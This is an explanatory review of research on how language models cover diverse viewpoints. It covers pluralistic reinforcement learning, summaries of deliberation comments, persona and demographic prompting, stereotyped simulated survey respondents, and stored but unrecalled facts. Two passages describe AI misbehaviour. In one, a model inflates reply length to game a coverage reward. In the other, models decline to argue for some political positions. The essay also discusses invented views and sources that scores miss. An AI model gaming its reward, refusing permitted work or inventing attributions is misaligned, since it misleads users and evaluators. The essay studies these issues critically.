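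*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) compares four ways to get several views into one reply. The user asks outright for several views in an *explicit* prompt but not in an *implicit* one. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, uses six small models, each trained on a different collection of text, and another model that merges what they write. The paper's own method trains a single model to give several views without an explicit request.

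They first fine-tuned each model on about 16,000 example replies that list views and then summarize them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. A reply could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the reference views, 0.3 for keeping the views it listed distinct, and 0.2 for correct formatting.

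To score coverage, the program compares the meaning of each view in the reply with each view in the reference set. It pairs two views if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough. Each reference view can be used only once, so three vague sentences can't all get credit for the same view. When the researchers trained a model without this matching procedure, the score on situations with five reference views dropped from 54.6 to 39.4.

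The test had 2,000 social situations, each with five to more than ten reference views. A separate program estimated the probability that the generated text implied the reference views. These are the average probabilities, in percent.

| Model | Implicit prompt | Explicit prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
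| Qwen3 8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | not reported | 34.0 | not trained |
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | 39.2 | not trained |

Modular Pluralism scored 39.2, the same as GPT-5.4 with an explicit prompt. Fu and colleagues also report how often the probability exceeded 0.33, a low bar. The four small models passed it 14% to 17% of the time with the implicit prompt, 20% to 32% with the explicit one, and 74% to 79% after training. GPT-5.4 passed it 52% of the time and Modular Pluralism 54%. Every method did worse on situations with more than ten reference views than on those with five.

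Every model tested with both prompts covered more of the list when asked for many views. The gains ranged from about 4 to 11 points. Fu and colleagues call them marginal, and they are a small part of the list, but they are a fair improvement on such low starting scores. The larger models have no score for the implicit prompt, so it's unclear how much asking helps them.

Fu and colleagues say their method achieves the highest "correct coverage" of human perspectives, but a view counts as correct only if it matches a reference list that a language model drafted. The list comes from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a ChatGPT model proposed values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, and human reviewers checked the proposals. Fu and colleagues then removed duplicates and used a language model to add views wherever a situation had fewer than five. The reviewers' approval is some evidence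 that the views are sensible, but nobody surveyed a population to find out who holds them. A real minority view that is missing from the list earns no credit, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may lean toward the values of majority groups.

This probably also overstates how well the trained models perform, because they were trained on lists from the same dataset. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, their lead over the same models given an explicit prompt instead was much smaller.

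| Model | Explicit prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | not trained |

GPT-5.4 came first here with only an explicit request. The two tests use different scales, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the change in ranking suggests that part of the earlier lead came from learning what ValuePrism's lists look like.

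When one of the training runs rewarded the model for coverage alone, without the points for distinct views, replies kept getting longer, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the model was inflating its output to raise its coverage. The length leveled off when those points were restored. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts OvertonBench's measure to statements meant to bridge political factions, likewise warns that longer texts could inflate coverage.

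The points for distinct views only discourage repetition. The coverage score, like the SimpleQA scores for verbalized sampling, does not penalize invented items, so a view that nobody holds doesn't lower the score as long as it differs from the others in the reply.

### When the minority opinion is already in the text

A model may leave out a view because it never learned it, but models also leave out views that are in the prompt. Citizens' assemblies and other public deliberations can produce thousands of written comments, which organizers increasingly use language models to summarize. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how fairly models do this. The researchers wrote ten questions on technology, social media and public policy, and collected opinions from 300 Americans on each, for a total of 3,000.

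Five models then summarized sets of ten or more of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, read a summary, and rated how well it represented their opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable for decision-making it was. The researchers used most of these ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models against individual opinions that each model had been given. The summaries consistently represented minority positions less well than other positions. The order of the opinions in the input also biased the summaries.

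These scores are predictions and could be wrong. DeliberationJudge's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, though the best general-purpose model in the same comparison reached only about 0.20. If DeliberationJudge is worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary than common ones, its scores would exaggerate the gap.

Still, the models did not have to remember anything in this task, so the omissions must have come from how they chose what to keep, not from a lack of knowledge. A summary has to drop something, and a point that forty people made is easier to notice and to justify keeping than one that two people made. The same thing can happen when a model answers from memory, because a reply of a few paragraphs also includes only some of what the model could have written.

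Asking for more views may well repair such an omission. But the student asking about the Black Death can't tell whether the model left out the virus theory for brevity or never learned it. If the model never learned it, the same request may produce the "Padua school" instead. Someone reading a summary could at least search the original comments for any opinion that looked doubtful.

Models may also withhold views they know how to argue for. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models will argue for. Most were unwilling or unable to argue for left- or right-wing authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing but socially liberal ones. Most would argue for more extreme versions of left-wing liberal views. The range of positions that Meta's Llama would argue for widened steadily from version 2 to version 4. The results don't separate refusal from inability, but a model that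 can describe authoritarian politics in a history essay presumably has the knowledge to argue for it. Asking such a model for more views may produce extra variants of the positions it already argues for.

### Whether anyone holds the extra views

None of these studies checked whether the people, schools of thought or quotations a model gives when asked for more views are real, or whether real people hold the views the model attributes to them.

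Their scores would not reveal the problem either. Suppose a model describes all three groups' positions on the carbon question well, then adds a fourth position and a quotation from an "Antwerp school" of economists, all of it invented. The reply could still get full marks on OvertonBench, because each participant judges only whether their own view is there. Under Fu and colleagues' scoring, the Antwerp school would not lower the score and would count as a distinct view. People rating how well a summary of a public deliberation represents them would have no particular reason to object to the invented school.

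Fu and colleagues' training encourages the model to attach a name to each view, because part of the formatting reward goes to lines that begin "In the perspective of", followed by a name. The names need not refer to people, since ValuePrism is about values, rights and duties, but no part of the reward depends on whether anyone holds the view. The closest thing to a check is that GPT-5.4 rated replies for factuality, helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement. The main results average all five ratings, with the trained Qwen3 8B scoring 4.73 and the same model with an explicit prompt scoring 4.37. A pleasant, well-organized reply could score well on that average even if it attributed a view to an invented economist.

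*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, argues that researchers should measure *validity* as well as coverage. Validity is the share of a model's views that match something in the reference set. The review also recommends checking automated judges against human ones, particularly on perspectives the judge has little information about. This is especially important here because a judge model that wasn't trained on any text about a small religious movement's position on emissions has little basis for distinguishing that position from the Antwerp school's.

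*PERSPECTRA* (2026) gave models collections of arguments and asked how many distinct viewpoints they contained, and the models overestimated the number. This is indirect evidence about how models list views from memory, which is a different task from counting them in a text. But a model that mistakes two phrasings of one opinion for two opinions could easily pad a list in the same way, and a user who asked for eight views might get four, each stated twice.

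The closest thing to a measurement of both sides comes from creative tasks. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared responses from five open models with human ones. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, instead of the prompt. When they raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 on a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the share of human responses that were close to at least one model response rose from 21% to 50%. In the same outputs, the share of model responses that were close to at least one human response fell from 97% to 92%.

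The gain in breadth is large and the loss is small, but the second figure is hard to interpret. A fresh sample of human responses scored only 90% on it, lower than the models did, so a response that resembles nothing in the reference set may still be legitimate. The same problem would arise with opinions, since a view that none of the 60 people gave in answer to the carbon question may be made up, or someone outside the sample may hold it.

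## Asking the model to answer as a member of a group

A user can ask the model to speak for one group instead of asking for every view at once. A *persona prompt* asks the model to answer as a character, such as a retired nurse who loves gardening. In *sociodemographic prompting*, the character is a short list of attributes such as age, race, gender and education. Pollsters and marketers use such prompts to produce artificial survey respondents, partly because real members of small groups are hard to reach. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) note in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* that one round of a major American survey panel includes roughly 30 Black Republicans. A model can generate responses for a thousand simulated Black Republicans at little cost.

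A user who asks a model to answer as a nurse knows that the nurse is invented, but someone may still take her answers as evidence of what nurses think. If nurses don't think that, the model has fabricated a typical opinion and attributed it to them. This fabrication is hard to notice because a stereotype is what an outsider expects to hear.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, explain why ordinary training would lead a model to stereotype groups. People writing online rarely mention which groups they belong to. A blind person's post about taxes usually doesn't mention blindness, so a model can't connect the post to blind people. Text that does mention blindness often comes from sighted people. Training also favors the most likely continuation, so the model's answers show little of the disagreement within a group.

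They tested this on four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants and 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. On the question of what life in America is like for the group, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Their answers as a White person were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure.

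### Book reviews by invented readers

Personas can still widen the range of what a model writes. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured this with reviews of 100 popular books. For each book, they took 1,500 human reviews from Goodreads, all written by 2017, before LLM chatbots existed. They used 1,000 as a base set and held out the other 500 for comparison.

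A program splits the base reviews into sentences and groups those with similar meanings into *aspects*, such as disappointment with the ending. It then counts how many of each review's sentences fall under each aspect and uses these counts to sort each book's reviews into five clusters, called *perspectives*. One perspective might contain reviews that are mostly about the romance, and another might contain reviews that are mostly about the prose and the historical detail.

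Five models then wrote 100 reviews of each book in each of three settings. The default setting used a prompt asking for a rating and a review, at a temperature of 0.7. The second used the same prompt at a temperature of 1.5, which makes the output more random. In the third, the model wrote each review as a different persona. These are the percentages of aspects and perspectives from the human reviews that appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

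| Model | Aspects: default | Aspects: high temperature | Aspects: personas | Perspectives: default | Perspectives: high temperature | Perspectives: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 51.9 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 76.1 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
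| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 44.4 |

The held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini mentioned nearly everything that human readers mention, but its reviews of a given book fell into only 1.6 of the five clusters on average, compared with 4.9 for the human reviews. The aspect score is also lenient, because one sentence anywhere in 100 reviews is enough to cover an aspect. Gemini's aspect coverage is close to Overton pluralism, in which every view appears somewhere, but rarer aspects came up less often than among real readers.

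The low perspective scores are harder to interpret. A perspective here is a mix of topics, so it doesn't measure which side a reader took. If Gemini always writes a few sentences on the plot, then the characters, then the prose, its reviews will be in the same cluster even when their opinions differ. The held-out set also had up to five times as many reviews as each model wrote, though a 64-point gap is probably too large for that to explain.

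Personas beat high temperature in the first three models. In both OLMo models, high temperature covered more aspects than personas and at least as many perspectives, although the paper's text states that personas did better in every model. So personas don't reliably produce more variety, at least from small models.

Personas had similarly mixed results on star ratings. They brought the model's average close to that of human readers, but the simulated readers' ratings still varied less than real ones. Human readers gave an average of 3.52 stars, while GPT-4.1 mini gave 4.07 by default and 3.48 with personas. The standard deviation with personas was 0.70, compared with 1.30 for humans.

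Some of the added breadth may be real recovery. Majer and colleagues estimate that a collection of web text used to train OLMo contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, with pages on 77 of the 100 books. However, their method can't distinguish recovery from invention. Suppose Gemini, writing as the retired nurse, complains about a hospital scene that isn't in the book. If the sentence resembles none of the human groups, the program drops it as an outlier before calculating the scores. If it resembles real complaints about implausible scenes, it counts as coverage.

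The researchers also didn't compare the nurse's review with reviews by real nurses. Wang and colleagues found that random personas usually gave the widest range of responses, and that no model needed race, gender or other sensitive attributes to reach its widest range. Even astrological signs worked well for one model. A persona can evidently add variety just by changing the prompt, so variety isn't evidence that the model knows what the group thinks.

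### Whom a demographic profile helps

We need a group's opinions to test whether a profile that names the group brings a model closer to it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used ratings from 971 people, who judged how polite workplace emails are, how intimate tweets are and how offensive Reddit comments are. Each of the 7,210 texts had about six ratings on a five-point scale. The researchers asked 23 open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, to rate the same texts with and without a profile.

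For each text, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five answers with the ratings from one group:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the model's probability must move to match the group) / 4

A perfect match scores 1, and a model scores 0 if its answers are all at one end of the scale and the group's are all at the other. The effect of a profile is the similarity score with it minus the score without it.

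One comment attacked politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one the middle of the scale, and one "very offensive". When prompted with a woman's profile, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", giving a similarity of 0.67 to the women's ratings. Four raters can't represent women in general, but the example shows how a model can portray a divided group as nearly unanimous.

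Profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 post-trained models, they helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. Profiles for White people and men brought the post-trained models slightly closer to those groups, while profiles for Black people, Asian people and women moved the models further from the groups described. The losses were largest for offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A loss of 0.074 is like moving all of the model's probability about 0.3 steps in the wrong direction. No minority profile worsened the match on politeness. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

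The next table shows how far each group's average rating really differed from the overall average, and how far the profile moved the post-trained models' ratings. The scale runs from 0 to 1.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift from profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift from profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
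| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

This comparison measures a stereotype directly. Women found the comments no more offensive than other people did, but models given a woman's profile rated them noticeably more offensive. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, and the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Giving the models an Asian profile moved their politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

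A closer match to a group's ratings doesn't prove that the model represents the group accurately. On average, the models rated the politeness of emails at 0.38 and people rated it at 0.58, so almost any profile that raised the rating improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. The findings cover three tasks in English and no frontier models, but they give users good reason not to assume that naming a minority brings the answer closer to its views.

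### Exaggerated differences and missing ones

Newer studies disagree about whether models make groups too different or too alike. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found exaggeration. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models on questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. For each question they calculated

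η² = variation between groups / total variation

Group membership explains 0% of the variation in answers if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 100% if it determines the answer. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

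A high η² can come from too little variety within each group or too much distance between groups, but Chen and colleagues found that the distances were also two to four times too large. In up to 41% of comparisons on the World Values Survey, a model showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was 10 points or less, so anyone looking for a distinctive group opinion would have found one that doesn't exist.

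The models weren't good at predicting individuals' answers either. Chen and colleagues compared them with a table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time and no model did better. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 points behind the table.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite problem. In the median model's answers, among 11 models, differences between groups were about a fifth of their real size. Adding the respondent's profile to the prompt nearly doubled the number of differences the models detected, but they still missed most. About one in nine of the differences they detected was in the wrong direction. On one question where two racial groups differed by 17 percentage points, seven models put them within 5 points of each other even with race in the prompt.

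Both results may be right, because models seem to exaggerate some group differences and miss others. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared GPT-4o mini's answers with American surveys from 2017 to 2021. On average, the model made party supporters almost twice as distinctive as they really are, but did not exaggerate differences by race. On one question about money worries, it moved high earners' answers 2.5 times too far from the average. On a question about job worries, it gave Hispanic respondents exactly the same answers as everyone else, although the real difference was large. *Necessary for What?* also found that models overstated a difference by income and missed one by race.

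More capable models usually predict the direction in which groups differ correctly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 real differences between groups in recent opinion surveys. In 14% to 20% of cases, the models predicted the national figure. Counting those as half right, they scored 79% to 83%, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. About one in eight of the differences the Claude models did predict were in the wrong direction. This is much better than guessing, but a user who asks for one group's view can't tell which answers are wrong.

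### Unusual combinations of views

Many people hold views that are in the minority within their group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, calculated that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a persona with an explicit stance, such as a liberal who wants more military spending, and asked for statements that person would make. When a political persona had a typical stance, 92.5% of the statements supported it. When the stance was atypical, the share fell to 75.9%, and some statements supported the stereotypical position instead, even though the prompt specified the atypical one.

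Those models are now old, but the problem persists in small models. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on real survey respondents, many of whom had views unusual for people like them. Given only a description of the person, the models chose the right answer 27% to 29% of the time. They tended to give generic answers instead.

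Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on a different task, estimating how a whole group would answer. The models did no worse on unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists, than on common ones once the researchers subtracted the error expected from small samples. Without that correction, unusual groups seemed harder because surveys contain few such people, which makes the real figures imprecise.

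The models did badly on both because they mostly ignored one of the two identities. The researchers first recorded the errors each model made for Black respondents alone and for Republicans alone. If a model used both facts about a Black Republican, its errors should be roughly the sum of those two sets, but if it used only one, it should repeat the errors for that identity. In 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, a single identity explained the errors better than the sum did.

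That percentage needs a benchmark, since chance errors can make either explanation look better. In simulated data, a single identity was the better explanation 40% of the time when the model combined both identities, and 84% when it used only one. The figure was 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, both close to the 84% for using only one identity. Telling GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to combine the identities, or to reason step by step, did not help.

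Race and religion separate real Americans' opinions more than the other attributes in the study, but models dropped them more often than the survey data justified. When GPT-4o mini's persona had both a race and a party, the answer resembled the party's more than the race's 73% of the time. Someone who asks it for a Black Republican's opinion will therefore usually get a Republican's, with no indication that the model ignored race.

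In the two open models that the researchers could examine before and after instruction tuning, the base versions neglected race and religion just as much as the tuned versions, so tuning is not the main cause of the neglect. Occhipinti and colleagues, by contrast, found that profiles harmed minority groups only in post-trained models. These are different failures, so changing post-training might fix the second without the first.

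### Giving the model more about the person

Defenders of simulated respondents reply that a few demographic labels describe a person poorly, and that a richer description reduces the error. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, using data from 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website where people voted on questions from euthanasia to chess. They asked nine open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict whether a user agreed with a statement, given no information about the user, the user's demographics, the user's earlier stances, or both demographics and stances.

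The researchers gave the models the oldest 80% of each person's stances and tested them on the rest. They removed earlier stances that closely resembled a test question so the models couldn't copy the answer. The score averages how well a model identifies agreement and disagreement, and guessing gives about 50.

| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
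| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Games | 45.7 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 52.4 |

Earlier stances beat demographics by only half a point overall. They helped more with sports and games, where age or income reveals little about what someone thinks. Demographics did slightly better on religion and politics, but they included each user's religious and political ideology. If you know that someone is agnostic, you already know most of what they think about God, so the comparison understates the value of knowing a person's beliefs. Even the best model, Phi-4, reached only 63.5 when given all the information about a user.

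Other results favor the defenders more clearly. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) built personas from answers to 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey. These matched real groups better than the other methods tested, especially for small groups. Chu and colleagues raised their three models' accuracy to between 38% and 41% by adding a series of the person's answers and training the models to stay consistent with them. However, accuracy on religion barely improved on average. Because the method involves training, an ordinary user can't get the same gain with a longer prompt.

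Richer descriptions also have limits. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study of "digital twins", simulations of particular people. The twins' answers correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated, and varied less than human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that more detail can't remove this flattening, because a persona treats identity as fixed while real people act differently in different situations. It also cites evidence that the models which follow their personas most closely produce the most polarized simulated populations.

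The defenders are probably right that better information helps. But someone has to survey the small group before its answers can be used to build personas, and the prompt then supplies much of the minority view that the model gives back. This is useful to a pollster whose survey left out a question. A user who knows only the group's name has no such answers to provide, so the model has to rely on whatever it associates with that name.

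## Rare facts a model has stored but does not recall

Surveys can show that a model misdescribes a group's opinions, but not whether it ever learned them. It is easier to test whether a model has learned a fact, because researchers know the correct answer. They can give the model that answer, or the text that originally surrounded it, and see how the model responds. The result matters because a prompt can only recover what the model has stored.

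### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models store more facts than their answers reveal. They used about 1,700 questions with one correct answer that is hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They then scored all the answers in several ways and calculated, for each way,

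K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

Some of the scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer or calls it correct when asked. Another score uses the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally before producing an output. The researchers used 2,000 questions about other facts to train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones based on these numbers. They define a model as having *hidden knowledge* if the internal score ranks answers better than any score based on its outputs.

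One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores Gemma 2 gave six answers.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
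| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma will almost certainly answer this question with "BMW". It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first.

The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies a lot between models. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never wrote the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. That share fell to 7.2% after excluding questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1% or more.

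The 9% may be somewhat too high. The probe was trained on correct answers that exactly matched the dataset's wording and wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, so it may partly have learned to give higher scores to answers written like dataset entries. The correct answers that the researchers added are always written that way. The probe can also rank an answer first while giving it less than an even chance of being correct, as it did with "Volvo Buses".

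### What repeated requests can reach

Asking the same question again won't recover an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts. Choosing better among the attempts doesn't help much either, mainly because the correct answer is often not among them. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the models' single most likely answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Taking the most common of the 1,000 answers raised this to 22.0%, and letting the probe choose raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the pool, the probe's choices were correct 32.0% of the time.

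This limit applies to repetition, but not necessarily to prompting in general. The researchers used one plain instruction for each model and note that a carefully crafted one might do much better. Asking for a list, as verbalized sampling does, can also change what the model writes, although this helped far more with chemical elements than with SimpleQA's obscure facts.

A user who already has candidate answers can ask the model which is right. In every test, the best output-based score was the probability that the model would call an answer correct, so the models could often verify an answer that they were unlikely to write. Asking them to rate each answer numerically worked poorly in early trials, however, and in the Volvo example, Gemma was as likely to accept "BMW Group" as "Volvo Buses".

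Further training can bring some of these answers forward. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for correct answers to factual questions. The test questions covered none of the facts in the training questions, so the models can't simply have learned the answers during this training. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, rose from 30% to 46%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the model before this training improved accuracy far less.

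Before training, the researchers had sampled 128 answers to each question and counted how many were correct. Among questions that a model initially got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct answers out of 128, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6% to 13% of those with none. After training, the models often did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, they could usually reach the same facts before training, so training mainly made rare correct answers more common.

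However, if the right answer comes up once in 128 attempts, a user who repeats the question that many times also gets 127 answers that aren't right, and nothing marks the correct one. Training didn't help on SimpleQA, where Llama fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. Either the models had not stored those facts, or they produced them too rarely for the training to reward them.

### Encoding and recall

Probes need access to a model's internals, which companies like OpenAI and Google don't offer for their best models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Nitay Calderon and colleagues, tests whether a model has stored a fact without using that access. A model can fail to give a fact because it never stored it (an empty shelf) or because it stored it but can't recall it (a lost key).

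Their test, WikiProfile, uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things in the order in which the article mentions them, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig. There are ten questions for each fact:

- Two questions test *encoding*, whether the model has stored the fact. The model reads the article up to the point just before the answer, about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.
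- Four questions test whether the model *knows* the fact without the article. Two run in the article's direction ("Where did Oasis play their first show?") and two in reverse ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").
- The other four are multiple-choice versions of the questions that test knowing.

The researchers collected eight responses to each question and calculated a grade:

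g = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

A model counts as encoding a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing it if g is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The models answered the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, but answered the encoding questions only without it, because thinking could let them work out an answer they hadn't stored.

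Every fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table shows what each profile would mean for the Oasis fact and the share of all facts that fit it for three of the 13 models.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Fills in the Boardwalk and answers all four questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
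| Recall with thinking | Fills in the Boardwalk, but needs to think to answer all four | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Fills in the Boardwalk, but misses at least one question even after thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't fill in the Boardwalk, but answers all four after thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Can't fill in the Boardwalk or answer all four | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

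In the fourth profile, a model might make a good guess based on other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands often played. The model may also have stored the fact in a form that the encoding test missed.

GPT-5 encodes about 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro about 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 encodes but fails to recall 34% of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as model size grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because many facts the smaller model had not encoded were encoded but not recalled by the larger one.

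The same pattern holds for rare facts. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. All the frontier models had a larger gap in recall than in encoding, though the smallest Gemma models also had large gaps in encoding. So when a frontier model can't answer a question about an obscure Wikipedia article, it has probably still stored the fact.

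Thinking recovers many of these facts. In models trained to think, 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known became known with thinking, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded. The paper also gives the second range as 5% to 15%, but its profile figures work out to about 19% for GPT-5 mini, so the wider range is right. These percentages can rest on very few cases, since only about 40 facts were not encoded in Gemini 3 Pro. Still, the difference suggests that thinking mostly helps the model recall what it has stored.

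The direction of the question also matters. GPT-5 correctly answered both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Reverse questions were no harder for any model when they were multiple-choice, so the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce. Rewording a question had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. A student who gets no correct answer to "Who blamed anthrax for the Black Death?" may therefore gain little by rephrasing it and more by asking "What did Graham Twigg blame for the Black Death?", though the student would need to have Twigg's name already.

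### How far the encoding test can be trusted

The hundred words of context are a weak point because they can help a model guess the answer. If an article has just described a Manchester band's early days, a model that knows the city's clubs well could fill in the Boardwalk without having stored where Oasis first played. Leaving out thinking reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model can make a simple association in a single step.

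The researchers tried to filter out guessable facts. They instructed the model selecting the facts to reject answers like "South Africa" for the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Further checks removed nearly two thirds of the remaining candidates. Many of the surviving facts look hard to guess. For example, one article names three founders of the Scottish band Love and Money and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages alone don't give away most answers. But a frontier model knows much more and can make better guesses from the same passage. A stronger check would be to test it on similar passages about events after its training ended, because every correct completion would then be a guess.

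In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller hint and did control for guessing. They started the model's answer with the first token of the correct one and let the model finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Some of these corrections may be guesses, because the first token narrows the possible answers, just as a person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris.

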